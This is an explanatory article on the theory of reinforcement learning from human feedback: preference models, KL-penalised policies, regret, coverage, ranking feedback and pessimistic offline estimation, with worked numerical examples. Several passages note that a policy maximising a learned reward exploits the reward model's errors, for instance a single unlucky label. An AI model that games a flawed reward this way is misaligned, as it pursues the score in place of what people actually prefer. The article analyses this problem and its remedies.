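# What reinforcement learning from human feedback requires of the feedback: samples, computation and human queries

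## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the three costs theory counts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to maximize it. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward. For example, there is no formula for how helpful an answer is, and rewarding a rough stand-in such as length soon produces long, useless answers. People can still compare two answers and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

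RLHF is now a standard stage in training language models, and researchers have also applied it to robots and games. Theorists ask how much interaction, computing time and human labelling RLHF takes, and what must be true of the labels for the trained model to be good.

### The pipeline

Much of the later work starts from the method used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors did the human work, starting by writing good answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference policy. A policy is the rule a model uses to pick outputs; for a language model, it is the probability of each response given a prompt.

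Next, the contractors ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings. This second network takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. Last, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. That step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Because it used the reward model in place of the contractors, any mistake in the reward model directly affected the policy's training.

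The reward model learns about people only through the feedback channel, the noisy and biased process that turns a pair of outputs into a human label.

### From choices to scores

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

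When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response's chance rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, 95% when they differ by 3, and 99.75% when they differ by 6. At a difference of 6, the label carries very little information about the size of the difference. The curve σ is the logistic function, one example of a link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Some theorems allow other link functions.

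The standard way to fit the rewards is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Suppose four people compare the same two answers and three of them choose A. If A wins with probability p, the chance of these labels is proportional to p³(1 − p), which is largest at p = 3/4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, about 1.1. If all four people had chosen A, the estimate would have had no finite value, because a larger difference would always fit better. Theorists usually prevent this by assuming a known bound on the rewards. With many pairs, maximum likelihood maximises the sum of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the dataset.

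Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

Many theorems also assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. For a language model, the features could be the network's final internal representation of the text, which Liu, Shi and Sun list as 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. But engineers normally train the whole network on the comparisons, which changes the features during the fit, so a bound proved for fixed features is not a guarantee about a deployed language model.

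### The KL penalty and its solution

Training a policy to maximise the learned reward and nothing else invites it to drift towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one prompt, this divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y drawn from the new policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. The training objective is

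J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the number β sets how expensive it is to move.

This problem has an exact solution, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state as

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The probability of each response under π_r is its reference probability times the exponential of its scaled reward, divided by the total Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximizes J because, for a single prompt x, J(π) equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the last term depends on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when π = π_r.

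Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544, so B's probability rises to about 0.40. The average reward is then 0.40 and the penalty 0.11, for an objective of 0.295. Keeping the reference policy would score 0.2. Always answering B would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of ln 5, about 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty and raises B's probability in the solution to 0.93. A response that the reference policy never produces stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

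The solution has a formula, but using it directly is infeasible for text because Z(x) sums over every possible response. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning to approach the solution in small steps, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula instead. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels from the difference between their rewards, and one can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

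### One response or a long sequence

Theorists study RLHF in two settings. In the first, the contextual bandit, the policy receives a prompt (the context), gives one response and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in this setting.

A robot takes a series of actions, each of which can change its situation, so its task is modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, an agent observes a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The episode ends after H steps. The sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H, is called a trajectory, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. A person who compares two trajectories gives one label for the pair. If each trajectory has 50 steps, the learner gets only that label for 100 actions, and the label does not show which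 action mattered.

One can model text generation as a bandit problem, where the whole response is a single action, or as an MDP, where each word fragment is an action and the text so far is the state. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) find the bandit view appealing mainly because it leaves no dynamics to explore, since appending a word always has the same effect. In an MDP with unknown dynamics, the learner must also find out where its actions lead. The simplest MDP is tabular, with a finite list of states and actions. A linear MDP replaces the list with d features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them.

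The theory began with the duelling bandit problem, which Yue and Joachims studied in 2009. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the duelling bandit is its special case with one state. Many later algorithms with guarantees are duelling-bandit methods adapted to handle states and transitions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gave the approach much of its modern shape. People compared short segments of trajectories, and the stated aim was to produce behaviour they preferred while asking them as few questions as possible. The name RLHF came into use some years later.

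### Measuring what a learner achieves

Regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 per episode. A learner earns 0.5 per episode for its first 100 episodes, then finds a policy that earns 0.88 and keeps it for 900 more. Its regret is 100 × 0.4 + 900 × 0.02 = 58. The suboptimality gap is the shortfall of the final policy alone, here 0.02. Regret is the natural measure when the learner practises on real users, who suffer its early mistakes. The gap matters more when all the training happens before release. Learning from comparisons means running two policies per round, so regret in that literature usually sums the losses of both.

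Most results are stated in "order of" notation, which omits constant factors. A regret of order √T, written O(√T), is at most some constant times √T after T episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√T. A tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives a typical result for the suboptimality gap. With linear rewards and a coverage condition on the features, the gap is of order n^(−1/2) in the sample size n, so halving it takes four times as much data and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much.

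The notation can make a result look better than it is, because the constant may be enormous. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, prove a regret bound for linear MDPs whose √T term carries a factor of d³H^(5/2). With ten features and ten steps, that factor is about 316,000. If the reward at each step is at most 1, two policies can lose at most 20 per round in total, so this term alone exceeds the worst possible loss until about 250 million rounds have passed. The bound still establishes how the loss grows, which is its purpose, but it doesn't predict how much data a small robot would need.

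Coverage describes how well the labelled data include the outputs that a given policy would produce. A common measure is the largest ratio, across outputs, of an output's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. If a policy gives some answer half the time and that answer makes up 1% of the data, the measure is at least 50, and it is infinite if the answer never occurs in the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes of struggling with a loss, where some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith. If the model offers only secular replies for comparison, no number of labels will reveal that preference. Across 21 language models, a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included one aligned with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Prompting a model to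 write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

Eluder dimension measures how often a learner can encounter an input whose value it can't predict from earlier ones. For a class of functions, it is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each new input, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on the new one. Suppose the reward is an unknown weighted sum of two features, such as accuracy and brevity. Once the learner knows the exact rewards of two responses with differently proportioned features, it can solve for both weights and predict the reward of any other response. The eluder dimension is therefore about 2, and for d features it is about d. If each of a thousand responses could have any reward regardless of the others, knowing 999 of the rewards would not help predict the last, and the dimension would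 be 1,000. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Wu and Sun apply the measure to reward differences between pairs of trajectories.

Offline RLHF learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the coverage of those comparisons limits what it can learn. In online RLHF, the learner can request labels on outputs from its current policy and so fill gaps in coverage as they appear. InstructGPT was mostly offline because most of its comparisons involved outputs of the imitation-trained models, with some from later policies.

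### Samples, computation and queries

Wu and Sun seek three kinds of efficiency at once. Sample complexity is the amount of data or interaction a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy; they track this statistical efficiency through regret. Computational complexity is how running time grows with the size of the problem. Query complexity is the number of times a person has to give a judgement.

The numbers of samples, computational steps and human queries can differ by many orders of magnitude. A simulated robot might run a million trajectories overnight for the price of the electricity, while its makers ask people to compare only a thousand pairs. At two minutes a pair, that is 33 hours of work, whereas a million pairs would take one person more than sixteen years of full-time work. Computation can still be impractical if, to choose the next pair, the learner must check every policy that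 might be the best. With 25 states and four actions, there are 4²⁵ ways to assign an action to each state, about 10¹⁵, and at a million checks per second a single pass takes 36 years. Wu and Sun made a similar criticism of earlier algorithms with good regret bounds, which they said were intractable even for tabular MDPs.

Counting labels separately from trajectories also changes the theorems. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner explores and models the environment without any labels, and only afterwards requests comparisons. The number of human labels it needs depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on the environment's dynamics, so an environment with complex dynamics and a simple reward requires many trajectories but few labels. Wu and Sun's algorithm decides during learning whether each pair is worth asking about, which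 creates a trade-off between regret and the number of queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines random exploration, which keeps the computation manageable, with batches of questions chosen to be informative.

Real datasets need the same care about units. Wu and Sun put InstructGPT's human feedback at 30,000 instances, which roughly matches its 33,000 ranking prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million in total. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent, so a theorem about n independent comparisons does not apply with n set to a million. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the engineers kept each prompt's pairs together.

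Newer collections vary widely in size. The Community Alignment dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs. For some of these, a stronger language model wrote a bad response and a weaker one wrote a good response, so the preferred answer was known in advance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. The query complexity was zero for all but about a million of the 40 million pairs. Those million passed through a stage that involved human annotators, but language models labelled many of them.

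The same team's experiments suggest that human labels still matter a lot. When the team added training data filtered only by language models to a small reward model, its average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be noise. With human filtering, the same model gained 2.3 points. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still describes collecting human preference labels as a key bottleneck.

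## How much one comparison reveals about the reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person chooses one answer over another depends on the difference in their rewards. If people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, A's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. If they choose B over C 80% of the time, B's reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. These differences add, so A's reward is 2.23 higher than C's, and people should choose A over C 90.3% of the time. Labels comparing A with C could disprove this prediction. The model therefore converts the rate at which people disagree about a pair into a difference in reward, and puts the differences for all pairs on one scale.

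Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the scale has no natural zero. In a linear reward model, a feature that is the same for every response to a prompt, such as the prompt's length, cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of data reveals its weight. This does no harm, because a policy does not choose its prompts. The scale has no natural unit either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that rewards can be divided by a temperature, a number that sets how noisy the choices are. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature gives the same labels, so theorists usually fix the temperature at 1.

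### When the best policy stays hidden

Finding the best policy can require knowing how much the rewards differ, as well as their order, because the goal is to maximize average reward and many policies produce a mixture of outcomes. The order would be enough if a policy could always produce the output with the highest reward. But a robot's action may end well or badly, and a language model trained with a KL penalty spreads its probability over several answers. The best spread depends on the size of the differences in reward. In the earlier example with β = 1, where B's reward was 1 higher than A's, the best policy gave B 40% of the time. If B's reward were 3 higher, that would rise to 83%, although the ranking would be the same.

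*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves two impossibility lemmas on how much comparisons reveal about the reward. In both, the learner already knows exactly where every action leads and how often people prefer each outcome to every other, so more data would not help.

One of the lemmas concerns labels without noise, which can fail to determine the best action. Suppose there is a good, a middling and a bad outcome, and everyone always prefers the better of any two. The link function is then a step from 0 to 1 where the difference in reward crosses zero. Action *a* leads to the good or the bad outcome with equal chance, and action *b* always leads to the middling one. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes fit the labels perfectly, but so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. Action *a* averages −0.25 under the first set, so *b* is best, and 0.25 under the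 second, so *a* is best. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that deterministic preferences over trajectories may leave no unique optimal policy.

Noise is therefore useful here, because without disagreement the comparisons don't reveal the size of a difference. People could settle the matter by comparing the two gambles directly, but in RLHF they see only one sampled outcome from each policy. If these are the only two possible reward functions, committing to either action risks a loss of 0.25, while tossing a coin between them limits the loss to 0.125. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to quantify such losses and propose choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward function that still fits the feedback.

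The other lemma concerns an unknown link function. Take A, B and C again, with preference rates of 70%, 80% and 90.3%. The logistic link explains them with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Now consider a link that rises from 0.5 with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3, and with slope 0.516 after that. It explains the same three rates with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Let action a lead to A with probability 0.61 and to C with probability 0.39, and let action b always lead to B, whose reward is 0. Under the logistic link a averages −0.024, so b is best. Under the other link a averages 0.005 and is best. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, which would make b best in both cases. The argument needs them in this order.)

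The choice of link can matter more than the tiny margins in this example might suggest. Under the logistic link, a is the better action once its chance of reaching A exceeds 62%. If the learner knows only that the link is increasing and treats the two outputs symmetrically, that threshold could lie anywhere between 50% and 100%. The reward gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and B, because 80% is more than 70%, but the three rates do not determine how much larger.

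More outputs would narrow the range. Two pairs with the same preference rate have the same reward gap under any strictly increasing link. So if each output in a long series beats the next one 60% of the time, their rewards are evenly spaced and form a scale for measuring other reward gaps. Three outcomes are too few for such a scale. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) studies policy learning with an unknown link. Given the lemma, any guarantee for that setting has to exclude problems like this one or allow a policy that is worse than the best one.

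### The slope of the link

How much a label reveals about the size of a gap depends on how steep the link is at that gap. Write Δ for the gap in reward and p = σ(Δ) for the chance that the better output wins. The standard measure is the Fisher information, which is the average squared derivative, with respect to Δ, of the log-probability of the label. If the better output wins, the derivative is σ′(Δ)/p. If it loses, the derivative is −σ′(Δ)/(1 − p). Squaring these and weighting them by their probabilities gives

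information = σ′(Δ)² / (p(1 − p)).

For the logistic curve, σ′(Δ) = p(1 − p), so the information one label gives about the gap Δ equals the curve's slope at Δ. After n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × slope).

| Gap in reward | Better output wins | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
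| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

At a gap of 10, the worse output wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand labels would all favor the better output with probability 96%, but at a gap of 8 they would still do so with probability 72%, so a unanimous result barely distinguishes the two gaps. Even so, a single label at either gap nearly settles which output is better. The order is much harder to find at a gap of 0.1, where it takes about 1,500 labels for a 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie.

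The steep fall in information comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Wu and Sun also mention a linear link, (Δ + 1)/2, for rewards scaled so that gaps stay between −1 and 1. Its slope is 0.5 everywhere, so the formula above gives 1/(1 − Δ²) for the information, which rises as the gap grows. The step link has zero slope at every gap except zero, so its labels carry no information about the size of the gap, as in the noiseless lemma.

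### Where the constant κ comes from

A theorem about many pairs needs one number that covers all of them. Wu and Sun assume that the slope of the link is never below 1/κ for gaps between −H and H. They allow each of the H steps in an episode a reward of up to 1, so two trajectories can differ by H. The logistic slope at a gap Δ equals 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)), which is smallest at the ends of the range. Hence

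κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H).

This is about 150 for H = 5, about 22,000 for H = 10 and about 485 million for H = 20.

The proofs use the constant κ to convert an error in a probability into an error in a reward. If a learner knows the chance of winning to within 0.001, the assumption guarantees the reward gap only to within 0.001κ. With H = 10, that is 22, which is more than the width of the whole range from −10 to 10.

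Zhu and colleagues' 2023 bound for maximum likelihood has the same form. It applies to a contextual bandit with a linear reward and a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs. Ignoring the confidence level, the error in the estimated weights is of order κ√(d/n), where κ has the formula above with a bound on the reward in place of H. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as κ², a factor of 485 million when the bound is 10. The same year, Wang and colleagues proved a bound on human queries for MDPs with a known link, which also grows with κ². They conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case.

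These figures are probably too pessimistic. According to the table, even a pair with a gap of 10 needs a number of labels proportional to κ, not κ². The square appears because the proof combines the largest label noise, which occurs at a gap of 0, with the smallest slope, which occurs at a gap of 10, although no pair has both.

A learner can also avoid the uninformative pairs. Suppose it needs to estimate the difference in reward between two outputs, which is 10, and four other outputs are spaced evenly between them. It can estimate the five gaps of 2 and add them up. This takes about 24,000 labels for a standard error of 0.1 on the total, instead of 2.2 million. Some later algorithms remove the exponential factor from the main term of their bounds.

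The value of κ also depends on how reliably people choose the better trajectory. If the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1, κ is only 5.1, regardless of the episode's length. But with the temperature at 1, this range implies that people would choose the best possible trajectory over the worst only 73% of the time. If people are more reliable than that, the rewards that fit their labels must span a wider range, which makes κ larger. For a language model that gets one score per response, H in the formula is the spread of those scores, not the number of words.

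### Ranking several outputs

Since one comparison reveals so little, an obvious remedy is to ask a person to rank several outputs at once. The usual model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best of K outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking an output with reward r is e^r divided by the sum of the same quantity over all outputs not yet picked. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best output comes first with probability 0.665 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.731, so the correct ranking has probability 0.486. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) points out that if the rewards are divided by a temperature, the ranking becomes certain as the temperature goes to zero. The noiseless problem then returns.

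One can fit rewards to rankings in two ways. The full likelihood uses the probability of the whole ranking. The other method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits a ranking of K outputs into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats each as a separate comparison, even though someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge for linear rewards in a contextual bandit, and that the full likelihood has the lower variance as the number of rankings grows. But their finite-sample error bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K², which they think comes from a loose analysis.

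The difference in variance is easy to calculate when all K outputs are equally good. The table gives the large-sample value of one answer under the Plackett-Luce model, measured in independent comparisons of two outputs drawn at random from the same K.

| Outputs shown | Pairs in the ranking | Ranking, full likelihood | Ranking, split into pairs | Best output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
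| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses about 6% of the information for four outputs and an eighth for nine, a modest loss given that it simplifies the computation. Counting the pairs as independent is a much bigger mistake, because a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs but carries only about as much information as 12 independent comparisons.

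The information in a full ranking of K responses grows roughly in proportion to K, so errors should shrink like 1/√K. However, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list three earlier guarantees for rankings whose error bounds grow as K² or K³. They prove a bound that improves with K for a contextual bandit with linear rewards. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt, chooses up to K responses and gets a ranking of them. If it chooses K responses in every round, the bound on the suboptimality gap is of order d/√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Going from two responses to eight halves this bound, or cuts the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given gap to a quarter. Their lower bound, of order d/(K√T), leaves room for improvement by a factor of √K, but the calculation above suggests that the upper bound is already about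 right.

Adding responses to a comparison helps only if they are informative. Lee and colleagues' algorithm starts with the pair whose comparison would reduce uncertainty the most. It then adds responses one at a time until it has K or until any further response would lower the average uncertainty of the set.

The bound also has a second term that shrinks faster with T but is exponential in B, the limit on the size of the reward weights. When the algorithm splits rankings into pairs, that term is of order d²e^(6B)/T. With five features, five options and B = 1, it exceeds the main term until about 20 million rounds have passed, ignoring constants. In the same team's simulations, with five features and 100 possible responses, larger sets clearly helped within 200 rounds, so the second term is probably far larger than it needs to be. With five options, the final gap was 0.04 for the full likelihood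 and 0.02 for splitting into pairs, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for a method that compared two options at a time. Splitting did better than the full likelihood, despite its higher theoretical variance, because the full-likelihood version had to approximate an average over possible rankings when it chose its options.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on two collections of real questions, with up to seven answers per ranking. But a reward model, not people, ranked the answers, so the experiment could not show whether a person ranks seven answers as carefully as two. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to rank no more than seven options, though OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine.

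Under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons of disjoint pairs within a ranking are independent. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner could therefore fill a list of K items with K/2 copies of A and K/2 copies of B and get K/2 independent comparisons from a single query, which cuts the number of queries by a factor of about K. They add that this reduction may be an artefact of the model, since a real person is unlikely to judge each copy afresh.

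In theorems of this kind, a ranking counts as one query, however much effort it takes. Sorting nine outputs can take 19 pairwise judgements even with the best sorting method, which is more than the 12 comparisons the ranking replaces. But the person reads only nine outputs, whereas 12 separate comparisons would involve reading 24. Rankings should therefore save the most effort when outputs are long and easy to choose between.

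### Picking a winner, declaring a tie and giving a rating

Many interfaces ask only for the best of several outputs. When the outputs are equally good, that answer is never more informative than two ordinary comparisons, however many outputs are shown. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies the case where the outputs differ in quality. In its setting, a person's impression of each item is the item's true reward plus random noise with variance at most V, and the learner must order a fixed set of items correctly except where two rewards differ by less than ε. The learner needs on the order of V/ε² answers if people give full rankings, and V/(P_min ε²) if they name only the winner, where P_min is the chance that the least popular item wins. Lower bounds match both rates up to logarithmic factors.

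For five items with rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 under the Plackett-Luce model, the worst wins 1.2% of the time, so the winner-only rate is 86 times higher. Much of that effort goes into ordering the bad items, which is unnecessary if the learner only has to find a good answer. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute an earlier, more favourable rate to an error measure that gives less weight to mistakes among poor items. Their algorithms work without knowing the noise distribution, as long as it is log-concave, as the normal and logistic distributions are. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' lemma on unknown links because the goal here is a ranking, not a policy with the highest average reward.

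*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a similar advantage for rankings on two small control tasks, a driving simulator and a lunar lander. Over 25 queries, the learner learned as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five.

Letting people declare a tie can raise or lower the information in a label, depending on the gap between the two rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes Davidson's 1970 model, in which the chance of "no preference" is proportional to the geometric mean of the two outputs' strengths. Suppose the constant of proportionality is known and makes a tie as likely as either win when the rewards are equal. Allowing ties then lowers the information in a label from 0.25 to 0.17 at a gap of 0, since a third of the answers are ties.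 At a gap of 2, the information hardly changes. At a gap of 10, it rises from 0.000045 to 0.0017, nearly 40 times as much, because people declare a tie about once in 150 comparisons but prefer the worse output only about once in 22,000.

Numerical ratings would directly measure the size of a difference, even without noise, if people used the scale consistently. Alovisetti and colleagues cite psychometric research suggesting that people struggle to give such scores but can order things reliably.

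## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

In offline RLHF, people label a set of n pairs once, and the learner must use only those labels. Chen and colleagues name two difficulties that face offline reinforcement learning in general: the data may cover too little, and their distribution may differ from that of the policy one wants to learn. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023, for a contextual bandit with a reward linear in d features, that both cause problems even when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

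### Where the fitted reward is accurate

Write θ* for the true weights, θ̂ for the maximum likelihood estimate, and xᵢ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs in pair i. The true reward gap in that pair is θ*·xᵢ and the fitted gap is θ̂·xᵢ. The earlier bound of order κ√(d/n), where κ depends on the slope of the link function, applies to

E = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)² ],

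the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the pairs that people actually compared. For the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, d becomes d + log(1/δ).

E is an average, so the error for any one pair can be much larger. If a pair makes up a fraction q of the dataset, the error in its gap can be as large as E/√q, which is of order κ√(d/(qn)), where qn is the number of times people compared that pair. The guarantee is therefore of order κ√(d/1000) for a pair with 1,000 labels and κ√d for a pair with one. Labels on other pairs improve this guarantee only if those pairs happen to test the same combination of features.

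### How one label can mislead the policy

A policy that maximises the fitted reward looks for the highest score, and the highest score may be one of the badly estimated ones. Zhu and colleagues built a problem with a single prompt and four outputs in which this happens. The true weights of the first two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for all four outputs and plays no part.)

| Output | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Fitted reward after an unlucky label |
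|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in n − 1 of the pairs and B with C in the remaining one. D is the best output and nobody compares it with anything, but the learner can still work out its advantage over C. D differs from C only in the second feature, as A does from B, so the many labels on A and B let the learner estimate that feature's weight accurately.

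The weight of the first feature depends entirely on the one comparison of B with C. B is worse than C by 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If B wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the assumed limit on the weights allows. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores for large n. The policy then picks A, which is worse than D by 1.0.

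Averaged over the randomness in that label, the loss is about 0.27 for large n, and further comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, although the printed proof covers only n above 500.

Nearly every label involves both A and B, so neither output is rare. Comparisons between an output that has the first feature and one that lacks it are rare, and counting how often each output appears in the dataset would not reveal this. Real data could easily contain many features that are tested this rarely. If 20 harmful features of weight −1 are each tested by a single label, the chance that at least one label is wrong is 99.8%, and one wrong label is enough for a maximising policy to exploit.

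### Scoring by the lowest plausible reward

The remedy is pessimism. The learner computes θ̂ as before, then forms a confidence set of all the weights that differ from θ̂ by no more than the error bound. It scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any weights in the set and picks the policy with the highest score.

For linear rewards this minimum has a formula. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the outputs that policy π produces, Σ the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the dataset, and f the radius of the confidence set. Then

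score(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖.

The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty that grows when the policy's features point in a direction rarely covered by the comparisons. Without the fixed reference vector v, the penalty could be very large for every policy, because the absolute level of the reward can't be learned from comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data for v.

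In the example, take C as the reference point, so that its score is exactly 0. A single win for B is compatible with a true gap of −1. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, A scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1, so the learner chooses neither. D scores 0.1 minus a margin that shrinks like 1/√n. The learner chooses C at first, which is only 0.1 worse than D, and switches to D once the margin is below 0.1. By the earlier calculation for a gap of 0.1, that takes about 1,500 labels.

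The general guarantee is a suboptimality gap of at most order κΛ√(d/n), where Λ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π* − v)‖ measures how well the data cover the best policy π*. If the confidence set contains the true weights, no policy's score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest score, so its true value is at least the score of π*, which is at most 2fΛ below the true value of π*. The bound therefore doesn't depend on uncertainty about other policies. In the example, Λ is about 1 for D, whereas the same quantity for A is about √n, which cancels the benefit of more data. The guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy badly, the learner still does about as well as a good policy that the data cover well.

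No method can do much better in general. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ², Zhu and colleagues prove that every learner has a gap of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem. This lower bound depends on d, n and Λ in the same way as the upper bound, but it doesn't include κ. The hard problems in their proof have d/3 prompts, each with one output that is either slightly better or slightly worse than a well-tested alternative. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the labels involve that output. With 10 prompts, 10,000 labels and Λ = 10, it gets 20 labels per prompt, enough to estimate its reward only to within about 0.45.

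These results rely on fixed features. For a smooth nonlinear reward, the same paper's error bound has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows, and the paper leaves open how to remove it. One also cannot directly compute the confidence set for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to substitutes, including the KL penalty used for InstructGPT, which they see as a way to keep the policy within the data's coverage.

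### What the data must cover

Without features, coverage depends on probabilities. Suppose the reference policy π_ref produced both outputs in every pair. A standard measure of how well the data cover a policy π is

C(π) = the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over outputs y drawn from π.

This average is never larger than the maximum ratio introduced earlier. All-policy coverage means C(π) is small for every policy the learner might choose. Single-policy coverage means C(π) is small for the best policy, or for whichever policy the learner is meant to match.

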